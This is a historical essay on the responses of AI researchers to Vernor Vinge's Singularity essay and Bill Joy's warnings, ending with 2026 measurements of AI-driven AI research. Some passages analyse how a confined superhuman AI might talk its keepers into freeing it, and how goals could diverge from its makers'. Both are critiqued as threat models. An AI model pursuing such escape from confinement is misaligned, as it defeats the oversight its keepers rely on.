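# How AI Researchers Answered Vernor Vinge's and Bill Joy's Warnings, 1993–2000

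## Vinge, Joy and academic AI in the 1990s

In 1993 Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, predicted that within thirty years technology would produce minds far more capable than human ones, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) could make humans extinct, and that people should therefore give up some research. Both pieces reached a wide public and dealt with machines that artificial intelligence (AI) researchers hoped to build one day, but neither man worked in AI or published where AI researchers did. AI researchers had spent much of the previous decade trying to recover from the embarrassment of their own earlier predictions.

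### Two authors from outside the field

Vinge (1944–2024) took a doctorate in mathematics in 1971 and began teaching at San Diego State University the following year. He retired in 2000 to write full-time, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor*. People in computing knew him mainly for his fiction. His novella "True Names" (1981) takes place largely inside a computer network, and Stewart Brand, introducing the magazine version of Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), counted the novella among the inspirations of "the current generation of online computer pioneers". His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* shared the 1993 Hugo Award, science fiction's best-known prize, and *A Deepness in the Sky* won it in 2000. His novels gave him real standing among programmers, but they did not oblige researchers to answer his forecast.

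Vinge also published in places where AI researchers had no obligation to respond. He first wrote about the Singularity in print in a January 1983 opinion column for the popular magazine *Omni*. The Singularity is his name for the point at which superhuman intelligence drives progress and earlier models of the future stop working. He presented the full essay in March 1993 at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision 21* (1993), give the meeting's purpose as fresh thinking about exploring and developing space "over the next thousand years". Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, was one of the other three keynote speakers. A slightly revised version of the essay then ran in the Winter 1993 issue of *Whole Earth Review*, a general magazine with roots in the counterculture. An AI researcher who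 read only the field's own journals and proceedings would have seen none of this. The first AI conference in Vinge's own list, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates from 2010.

Joy was much harder for computer scientists to overlook. As a graduate student at Berkeley in the 1970s, he became the leading figure behind BSD Unix, which the Computer History Museum describes as the first open-source operating system with built-in TCP/IP, the protocols the internet runs on. In 1982 he co-founded Sun, where he contributed to the SPARC processor and the Java programming language. The Association for Computing Machinery gave him its Grace Murray Hopper Award in 1986, and the National Academy of Engineering elected him in 1999.

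In February 1997 Joy also became co-chair, with Ken Kennedy of Rice University, of the President's Information Technology Advisory Committee (PITAC). Its interim report of August 1998 called for significantly more federal money for fundamental research in computer science, and Edward Lazowska, who chaired the board of the Computing Research Association, urged his colleagues to support it. The report appeared less than two years before Joy asked scientists to give up certain lines of research. By February 2000 he was an ordinary member of the committee. One of the two co-chairs who signed that month's letter from PITAC (2000) was Raj Reddy, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon who would publicly dispute Joy's forecasts later that year.

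Joy was a leading expert on operating systems, processors and networks, which gave weight to what he wrote about the future of hardware. But none of his achievements were in AI, and he was no better qualified than many other able engineers to judge whether a robot could come to think.

### AI after the expert-systems boom

Academic AI (the work of university departments, their allied laboratories and the field's main journals and conferences) entered the 1990s with less money and a worse reputation than it had a few years earlier. The boom of the early 1980s had rested on expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and chain the rules together to reach a diagnosis or recommendation. They were useful on narrow problems but failed just outside them. Nils Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, repeats a story about MYCIN, a medical expert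 system. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, typed in the details of an imaginary male patient and added that the man had undergone amniocentesis, a test done on pregnant women. MYCIN accepted the information because it had no rule about who can become pregnant.

Sponsors had expected far more, and Nilsson partly blames researchers who made exaggerated promises. At the 1984 convention of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Drew McDermott of Yale warned that inflated expectations might end in disaster, and spoke of an "AI Winter". It arrived a few years later. Several AI companies closed, and AAAI membership fell through the late 1980s and had levelled off at between 4,000 and 5,000 by 1996. Between 1987 and 1989 the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, cut its budget for basic AI and for Strategic Computing, a large programme with a strong AI component,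 from $47 million to $31 million.

Jacob Schwartz, the official who presided over some of those cuts, had a budget to manage, but he also objected to AI on intellectual grounds. He held that AI programs worked by searching through possibilities, that the number of possibilities explodes as problems grow, and that the field had repeatedly achieved small successes and then failed at the larger goals they seemed to promise. Nilsson is not neutral, since he lost a project in 1987, but he accepts much of this criticism. He also notes that the damage was uneven, since Carnegie Mellon's DARPA funding for speech understanding and autonomous vehicles rose in the same years.

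Researchers' stated aims changed most. During the AI winter, Nilsson writes, "One heard fewer brave predictions about what AI could ultimately achieve." People worked on components whose performance they could measure, such as speech recognisers and planners, and fitted them into larger systems built to help human users. When Jon Doyle and his co-authors listed the research areas of AI in 1996, building architectures that replicate human cognition came under one of ten headings.

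*A Report to ARPA on Twenty-First Century Intelligent Systems* (Grosz and Davis, 1994), which AAAI's president and president-elect edited a year after Vinge's talk, gives a fuller picture of the field's ambitions. (ARPA was DARPA's name at the time.) The report proposes four kinds of system: simulated worlds for training, assistants for finding information, software "coaches" that remember why a design team made its decisions, and teams of robots for work such as mine removal. The editors thought that limited versions should be possible within five years and that the full versions were at least one to two decades away. They also asked what would look like a wise investment in 2019, which is nearly the same horizon as Vinge's. Over that period, the leaders of the field foresaw robots working "under human supervision" and programs that raise their users' productivity. None of the report's seven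 research areas concerns machines more capable than people.

The older ambition survived, though. In *Eye on the Prize*, an article in AAAI's own magazine, Nilsson (1995) described how the field had moved from general problem-solving programs to what he called performance programs, which were highly competent in one limited area. He argued that the field was about to return to general programs, and that a new generation with humanlike competence would use the specialised ones as tools. A senior researcher could still make this argument in a respectable publication, but Nilsson knew he was arguing against the direction of the field.

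The decade's most famous AI result came in chess. In 1978 the best chess program in the world had lost a match to David Levy, a strong player well below championship level. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games. Deep Blue examined some 200 million positions a second and could only play chess. The match could encourage anyone who expected faster hardware to produce human-level AI (a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do), but it was equally good evidence for the view that AI succeeded one narrow task at a time.

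### The price of a failed forecast

Herbert Simon of Carnegie Mellon helped write some of the first AI programs in the 1950s and later won the Nobel Prize in economics. In 1965 he predicted that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a human can do. His failed forecast is unusually hard to excuse because he was an expert and gave a specific date. In 1985, during the expert-systems boom, the best commercial programs still lacked a child's common sense.

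People went on quoting Simon's prediction. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligentsia* (2000) recalled it in a report on a Carnegie Mellon conference where several speakers foresaw human-level machines by 2050. The report added that a student at the university could probably still earn a doctorate for a robot that loaded a dishwasher without breaking the glasses. *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), from the technology news site The Register, responded to Joy's article with similar doubts. It praised him for raising the dangers but questioned whether a robotic world was possible "in our lifetimes, if at all", citing the "relative failure" of AI.

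Vinge (1993) anticipated this objection in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, acknowledging Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. He responded by giving dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. To his credit, this made his claim testable, though readers who remembered Simon may also have seen it as the same forecast with a later date.

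Working researchers had little incentive to talk about human-level AI. They could win grants more easily by proposing a speech recogniser, and talk of human-level AI risked reminding sponsors like Schwartz of the last round of promises. Talking about its dangers had the same problem, because it presupposed that human-level AI could be built. It is harder to say whether these incentives explain how the field later responded to Vinge and Joy, since researchers had other reasons for keeping quiet.

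### Moore's law

Vinge and Joy both based their confidence on advances in hardware. Moore's law is the observation, first made by the chip engineer Gordon Moore in 1965, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Estimates of the interval usually range from eighteen months to two years, and forecasters often extend the law to computing power in general. If power doubles every *T* years, then over *t* years it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*). Over thirty years, it grows by a factor of about a million if it doubles every eighteen months, but only about 33,000 if it doubles every two years.

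Vinge took his version of the trend from Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) and wrote that his forecast rested largely on that trend. The forecast also depended on how far hardware still had to go, and Vinge reported wide disagreement about this. At a workshop that the supercomputer company Thinking Machines held in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion.

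These differences matter less if hardware performance keeps doubling, because even an enormous error about the brain then moves the date by only a few decades. A factor of a thousand is ten doublings, which take fifteen to twenty years, and a factor of ten billion is about thirty-three doublings, which take fifty to sixty-six years. Vinge admitted that if the pessimists about neurons were right, hardware performance might level off in the early 2000s and the Singularity might never come.

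Joy was better placed than Vinge to judge that proviso, and he had changed his mind about it. Engineers expected transistors etched in silicon to reach physical limits. In the *Wired* article, as quoted by Princeton Info's *Manifest Technology*, Joy wrote that molecular electronics, which replaces etched transistors with single atoms and molecules, should keep up the pace of Moore's law "for another 30 years". He expected the machines of 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, a gain of about twenty doublings.

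AI researchers had a reason to find all this less impressive than hardware engineers did. In the sliding-tile puzzle, a standard test for search programs, the twenty-four-tile version has about a trillion times as many positions as the fifteen-tile version, by Nilsson's figures. A program that simply tries every possibility would need forty doublings of computer power to make up the difference, or sixty years of Moore's law at the faster rate of one doubling every eighteen months. Yet in 1996 Richard Korf of the University of California, Los Angeles, and a co-author reported the first optimal solutions to a set of random twenty-four-tile puzzles. They credited a better heuristic, or method of estimating how far a position is from the goal. People who spent their careers on such problems had learned to expect progress from ideas, which nobody could forecast as they forecast hardware with Moore's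 law. Vinge partly agreed, since he expected the software to involve many false starts and thinking machines to appear only some time after the hardware had overtaken the brain.

### Mainstream, edge and research agenda

Mainstream AI researchers of the 1990s held posts in university departments or allied laboratories and built their reputations on work refereed by other AI researchers. Simon, Reddy, Nilsson and Barbara Grosz of Harvard, co-editor of the report to ARPA, fit this description, but Vinge and Joy do not. Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions did much to alarm Joy, was an inventor and entrepreneur with achievements in speech recognition, but he worked in his own companies and addressed his forecasts to the general public.

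Moravec had founded Carnegie Mellon's mobile robot laboratory and, by any institutional measure, belonged to academic AI. He forecast, in books for general readers, that robots would surpass us and that human minds would be copied into computers, but few of his colleagues adopted these views. His sympathy for Vinge's timetable is therefore weak evidence of what the field thought.

Even a widely accepted warning needs four things to become a research agenda: open problems stated clearly enough to work on, journals or meetings that will take the results, money, and people with the training and time. The 1994 report to ARPA illustrates all four. It divided its problems into seven areas and described what researchers already knew about each and what they should attempt next. *AI Magazine* printed the report, and the field's conferences were already open to papers in all seven areas. ARPA was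 a likely source of money, because two of its officials had suggested the meeting that led to the report. There were also people to do the work, since the report committee's thirteen members came from universities, companies and government laboratories that already employed AI researchers.

The marks can occur separately. Researchers can spend an afternoon in public debate, or publish a magazine rebuttal that states a problem worth solving, without anyone funding a doctoral student to work on the problem.

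## Vinge's 1993 essay on superhuman intelligence

Vinge argued in his essay that superhuman intelligence was coming soon and that nobody could prevent it or, once it existed, control it. He then listed research projects that a university computer science department could have started at once, none of which concerned safety.

### Four routes and a runaway

Vinge saw four ways technology might produce superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a single superhuman mind. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

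Vinge took the variety of routes to superhuman intelligence as a further reason for confidence that it would arrive. This reasoning holds only if the routes can fail independently, but he wrote that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware. An annotated reprint of his essay adds that the biological route also depends on it indirectly, so a stall in hardware progress would hinder all four.

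Vinge noted that most of the controversy about AI concerned whether a machine could equal a person. He had "little doubt" that if one could, people could build more intelligent ones shortly afterwards. He did not defend this step, but one could defend it from the hardware trend, since a program that thinks as well as a person should think twice as fast on a computer that is twice as fast. This argument only supports what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind like ours running at high speed. Strong superhumanity would be a better kind of thinking. To show the difference, he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

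Vinge expected runaway progress once superhuman minds did the inventing, since they could invent even more intelligent minds, each in less time than the last. He supported this with an analogy to evolution. Animals can adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests each solution in the real world. People can simulate "what if" cases in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought that minds running such simulations at much higher speeds would leave us as far behind as we have left other animals.

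Whether the process runs away depends on how quickly the intervals shrink. Suppose the first superhuman mind takes ten years to design its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The total is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … years, which never reaches twenty however many generations follow. If instead each improvement is harder to find than the last, by just enough to cancel out the designer's greater ability, every generation takes ten years and progress is steady. Vinge wrote that he saw no reason why the time scale should not shorten, but he did not consider whether the problems might get harder.

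Vinge expected the change to come suddenly and perhaps surprise even the people who caused it. He imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters."

### What Vinge took from von Neumann and Good

The word "singularity" came from the mathematician John von Neumann. In a tribute published in 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge himself considered superhuman minds essential to the singularity. Without them, he expected only a glut of technology that people would never properly absorb.

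Vinge took the idea of runaway machine intelligence from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The argument is strong for a single step, because a machine that designs better than the people who built it can presumably improve on their work. But an explosion requires many such steps in quick succession, and Good, like Vinge, assumed without saying so that the problems would not get harder too fast.

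Good was more hopeful than Vinge. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, as the blogger jefftk (2026) points out in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Vinge did not quote that sentence. He also left out Good's remark that "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously", although nine of his thirty listed sources are works of fiction.

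Vinge complained that Good had not followed the idea to its most disturbing consequence. Such a machine would not be humanity's tool, he wrote, "any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees." Good had also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. Vinge quoted this forecast without comment, seven years before the century's end.

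### The dates, and how the forecast could fail

The thirty-year forecast in Vinge's abstract ran to 2023. His text gives a more careful range, 2005 to 2030, which is the better one to judge his prediction by.

Vinge based his forecast largely on the hardware trend. The majority view at the Thinking Machines workshop was that hardware as powerful as the brain would arrive between 2002 and 2032, almost the same years as his forecast for superhuman intelligence. But he also expected thinking machines to arrive some time after the hardware, so if the hardware came at the late end of the workshop's estimate, superhuman intelligence would arrive later than he forecast.

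Vinge mentioned the workshop, "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", only when he asked whether the Singularity might fail to happen. It is weak evidence. His source was a personal communication from Kurt Thearling, and Vinge himself observed that the participants were not especially sympathetic to arguments against machine intelligence. They generally agreed that minds can exist in materials other than living tissue and that algorithms are central to minds, but they disagreed about how much computing a brain does.

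If the highest estimate was right, Vinge thought the Singularity might never come, because he doubted that hardware would keep improving for long enough. Each generation of chips is harder to design than the last, so he believed the trend could continue only if computers did more and more of the design work. Computers that could not think would be unable to do this, and performance would level off. The world would have some very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". He wrote that people would probably remember the period as a golden age, but that it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969. Vinge returned to the possibility in a 2007 talk for the Long Now Foundation, which his bibliography lists as "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

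Vinge allowed that the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose might also be right that machines cannot think. Penrose's objection is much more serious for his forecast than Searle's. Searle argued that a program can manipulate symbols correctly without understanding anything. Even if that is true, the runaway could still happen, since a machine could design better machines without understanding them. Penrose held that human mathematicians do something no algorithm can do, which, if true, would limit what computers can achieve. Vinge gave the two objections equal weight, perhaps because he had described his first route as involving computers that are "awake".

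### Could a cage hold it?

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He argued that each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a country that forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first.

Eric Drexler, whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* had made nanotechnology famous, agreed that superhuman machines were coming and posed a threat, but he believed that people could confine them physically, or build rules into them, and use their results safely. Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". Imagine, he wrote, that you are confined to your house with only a limited data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, you could surely come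 up with "helpful advice" that would also set you free.

At that ratio, one second outside is more than eleven days of thinking time for the prisoner, one minute is nearly two years, and one day is about 2,700 years. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would be more than 57,000 years of thought. If the prisoner needed ten years to devise its escape, its keepers would have a little over five minutes to notice.

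The trouble with this argument is that speed only gives the prisoner more time to think. It learns about its keepers only through the data link, and only as fast as they answer. If a keeper takes one minute to read a message and reply, the prisoner waits almost two years of its own time for each answer and receives at most 480 of them in an eight-hour day. It can think about each answer for a long time, but it cannot test approaches on its keepers any faster than they respond.

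The people confining the machine also control how fast it runs. They can run it at human speed, so that it gets one day of thinking per day instead of 2,700 years, or halt it between questions. They can also restrict its output, for instance by accepting only mathematical proofs that a simple program can check, so that no advice reaches a human being. Vinge also assumed that the machine would want to escape, as a person would, but he gave no reason why it must.

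Each of these precautions makes the machine less useful, however. People would build a superhuman mind largely for its advice on matters they cannot work out for themselves, such as business, medicine or war. If its keepers act on a plan they do not fully understand, the machine is already affecting the outside world, however securely it is confined. Vinge's argument is therefore convincing if the keepers want full use of the machine, but much weaker if they are willing to give up most of that use. To show that nobody would give it up, he has to appeal to competition.

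### Rules and competitors

Vinge's second argument, about Drexler's other safeguard, rests explicitly on competition. The safeguard is to build rules into the machine, like the laws that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey, the first of which forbids them to harm people. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. He regretted this, and called Asimov's dream a wonderful one, in which a willing slave with a thousand times your capabilities could grant your every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over.

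The argument assumes that safety rules make a machine less useful and that builders will not accept the loss. Vinge offers the first claim as an opinion, with no example. It is surely false of some rules. An owner wants a machine that does what the owner intends, so a rule that makes it more obedient or more reliable also makes it more useful. A rule makes the machine less useful to its owner when it protects other people against the owner's interests, or when checking each action slows the machine down. The size of the loss matters a great deal, because a government could probably persuade companies to accept a machine that was 1% slower, but probably not one that was half as capable.

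Builders might refuse to accept restraints on their machines, but governments do keep profitable products off the market. Drug companies must test a medicine before they sell it, and most comply even though an untested drug would be cheaper. Vinge's objection is stronger for superhuman machines, because a single unrestrained one may start a runaway that overtakes everyone else, whereas a dangerous medicine harms the seller's own customers. If small leads grow quickly, even a modest handicap could be decisive, and one company breaking the rules would be enough to defeat them. This case against rules is no stronger than the case for a fast runaway, which rested on an analogy.

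Vinge treated the handicap as a fact about rules in general. He did not ask how much ability a machine would lose under a given rule, or whether a better design could reduce that loss, though a computer scientist could have worked on both questions in 1993, at least with small programs. He went on to ask how bad life after the Singularity might be. Human extinction was one possibility, but he thought there might be worse ones, and pointed to the ways people treat animals. Superhuman minds might keep minds of roughly human ability as components in their machinery, some of them so single-mindedly devoted to their task that a person like them would be put in a mental hospital.

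### What he asked researchers to do

Vinge thought people could do more than wait. He wrote that "we are the initiators" and can still choose the initial conditions, although, as with an avalanche, it may be hard to tell which nudge is the right one. He suggested intelligence amplification (IA), which means raising human intellect through computers, networks and interfaces. He thought IA was very likely a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI, because human evolution has already solved the hardest problems. He judged that even in 1993, someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

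He listed seven projects that fitted within the computer science departments of the day:

- Let people steer programs through problems that researchers normally leave to the machine, such as hill-climbing, in which a program looks for the best solution by repeated small improvements.
- Combine the graphics of computers with the taste of human artists.
- Admit teams of humans and computers to chess tournaments, in the hope of doing for IA what the admission of computers had done for AI.
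- Build interfaces that do not tie the user to one spot.
- Design decision-support systems in which the user guides the program as much as the program informs the user.
- Use local networks to make groups of people more effective than their members.
- Treat the whole internet as a combined human and machine tool, which he thought might reach the Singularity before anything else on the list.

Vinge also proposed work further from computer science, including connecting nerves to silicon. He thought a link carrying only 100 bits a second would help stroke victims who otherwise had to pick words from menus. He even suggested giving developing animal embryos access to simulated neural structures.

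Most of the seven projects were ordinary good ideas. They resemble the information assistants and design coaches that Grosz and Davis recommended to ARPA a year later, and a department could have taken up any of them without believing in the Singularity. Vinge's contribution was the claim that this work was as profound, and potentially as wild, as AI itself, but he wrote that he was "not proposing that AI research be ignored or less funded."

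Vinge did not think intelligence amplification (IA) was safe either. He admitted that he had hoped to find "some clearly safer approaches", but after reviewing his proposals he was sure only that they might give people more options. One of his informal reviewers had warned that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite. Vinge added that people evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one. He did not answer this serious objection to his own programme.

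The essay therefore poses no technical safety problem. It does not propose testing a method of confinement, measuring how much a rule would limit a machine's abilities, or finding out what a machine is trying to do. The closest it comes is a principle that Vinge remembered from Good, though he could not find the source: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He liked the idea but conceded that it was hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. A computer scientist who accepted every step of his argument would have had good reasons to build better interfaces, but no way to tell whether they made the outcome safer.

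### The forecast in late 2026

The thirty-year period in the abstract ended in March 2023 with no publicly known superhuman intelligence, and Vinge died the following year. His more careful forecast has four years left and looks far more plausible than it did in 1993.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which a model succeeds on half its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If the doubling rate held until the end of 2030, time horizons would double more than thirteen more times and exceed a century of one person's working days.

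METR's time horizon trend seems solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. It is less clear what the trend measures. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) showed that going from three minutes to thirty is much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's results with records of real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google.

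Models are also weaker where success is a matter of judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The newest models were nevertheless "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

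Vinge's runaway depends above all on AI's ability to design better AI, and the companies that build the models now publish figures on it. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and other journalists reported that Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives more detail on the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude models rated how far AI had automated each type of work. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it.

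OpenAI estimates that the share of two- to four-hour research tasks its agents finished without human help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is within Vinge's range. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). This looks like the teams of humans and computers that Vinge proposed as IA, except that the machine's share of the work is growing quickly.

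These figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much faster the work goes. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can do little to narrow the range.

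A runaway requires more than a doubling of speed, because each gain has to bring the next one sooner, as in the series of halving intervals. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is better support than Vinge's analogy with evolution, but it covers only the first stage of the process he described.

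Few recent assessments discuss Vinge by name, but *The Singularity has been postponed*, by the economist John Quiggin (2026), does. It credits Vinge with popularising the idea in the 1980s and 1990s, and compares superhuman AI to fusion power, which is always predicted to be twenty years away. However, Quiggin relies on a review of Kurzweil that he wrote in 2005, so his argument is too old to settle what the measurements of 2026 mean. Naam's comparison with real work is a more serious challenge to Vinge's predicted date.

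The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects Vinge's prediction to hold with years to spare. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, give a 35–65% chance that AI able to outdo top human experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. The pace had surprised them too. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given so much acceleration by November a chance of under 4%.

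They forecast that AI will overtake human AI researchers in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows down. Vinge was certain that nobody would. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate the pace of frontier AI, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that its figures would change if they did. Vinge's date could therefore be too early, even if he was right about the technology, because he misjudged the competition among its developers.

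## How AI researchers received Vinge's essay before 2000

In September 1998, more than five years after Vinge's NASA talk, Robin Hanson asked an email list why he could find no coherent, editorially reviewed analysis of the Singularity. Hanson had worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA before he turned to economics, and he had spent the summer organising a debate on Vinge's idea. He would probably have known about any serious reply that AI researchers had published.

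Hanson's message, *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), is the most direct contemporary evidence that academic AI ignored the essay, but it is weak evidence. Another member of the list had just told him that Moravec, Drexler and many others believed in a very fast Singularity, and Hanson asked why none of them had published a proper case for it. Someone could still have written a rebuttal or cited Vinge in passing.

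A better test would be to count citations of the essay, year by year from 1993 to 1999, in *AI Magazine*, the main journals, and the proceedings of the AAAI conference and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). Searching for the word "singularity" would not help much, because roboticists already used it for a position in which a robot arm loses one of its directions of movement. Even a complete search would miss seminars and private conversations. Finding no citations would not show whether researchers had never seen the essay or had read it and thought it not worth answering. Nor would it show hostility, since papers in AI journals rarely cite talks from space symposia.

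General readers had more chances to come across the idea. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview in Wired, Vinge said the Singularity would happen within fifty years if he was right. This was a looser forecast than the one in his essay, and contributors to Hanson's debate were already quoting the interview in 1998. In the essay, Vinge predicted that critics of machine intelligence would have "good press" for a while yet because the hardware was not ready.

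### Vinge and AI researchers in the 1980s

Some AI researchers had heard of the Singularity long before the essay. Vinge told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke in 2003 that he first used the word in his sense on a panel at AAAI's 1982 conference at Carnegie Mellon, a few months before his column in *Omni*. He had told a similar story in *Locus* in January 2001, but the passage, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, mentions only a "scientific panel". In 1998 he recalled a remark from someone in the audience who thought that one version of the idea, in which people and their machines merge into a kind of global organism, had already happened centuries ago.

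These accounts agree, but they all come from Vinge, and the earliest dates from sixteen years after the event. A conference programme or another panellist's memory would be better evidence. Still, there is no particular reason to doubt him, and a room full of AI researchers could have contradicted him. Vinge's list of his nonfiction includes no AI conference before 2010, but because it leaves out this panel, it is poor evidence that he never spoke at one.

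Vinge also said that he met Moravec at the 1982 conference. According to the 2008 interview that Orban (2024) published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, Moravec agreed with everything except the word "singularity". He thought the change would be smooth and understandable to anyone taking part, and told Vinge, "I intend to ride that curve". If the story is right, at least one academic AI researcher accepted the forecast eleven years before the essay. But Moravec expected to go along with the machines, so he had little reason to work on safety.

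Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, was much more worried. He wrote an afterword for the 1984 Bluejay Books edition of Vinge's novella *True Names*. In a version of this "Society of Mind" epilogue dated October 1984, he predicted that people would stop writing programs as step-by-step procedures. Instead, they would tell large, intelligent programs what they wanted, and those programs would write the code.

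Minsky thought it would be dangerous to let programs choose how to achieve our goals, even before the programs became very powerful. As in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, we might find out too late that the servant had misunderstood the goal. He also thought people deceive themselves when they believe they know exactly what they want and merely have trouble expressing it. The "ultimate risk" would come when people built programs that could increase their own abilities. With machines that powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to put their goals ahead of ours.

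Minsky's account explains the danger better than Vinge's essay does. Vinge assumed that the machine would want to escape, whereas Minsky described how a machine could work against its makers because they had made a mistake about its goals, even if it had no humanlike wish for freedom. He also suggested that researchers could work on better ways of "expressing intentions" to a computer.

However, Minsky wrote this nine years before Vinge's essay, in response to a story about a computer network. He published it at the back of a science fiction book, where no colleague had to review it or reply. Krešo Josić of the University of Houston, who quotes the passage in a radio essay, considers the warnings in the novella and its afterword strikingly accurate. He also notes that D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* had already used the idea of AI escaping human control in 1966.

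Moravec posted a copy of Vinge's essay on the website of Carnegie Mellon, a major robotics centre, with the web material for the first chapter of his book *Robot*. This shows that he thought the essay worth reading, but not that his colleagues read it.

### Hanson's symposium

The most detailed discussion of Vinge's idea before 2000 took place outside AI research. In August 1998 Hanson announced in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* that he had invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's writings in up to 1,500 words each. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them all. In September the debate moved for two weeks to the Extropians email list, whose members hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. In his introduction, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson explained that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that they rarely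 examined any one claim critically.

None of the thirteen was an established academic AI researcher. Hanson, who had earlier worked in AI, came closest. Alexander Chislenko was working on a model economy of software agents, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, still a teenager, wanted to build a self-improving AI. The others included the novelists Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, and Michael Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing.

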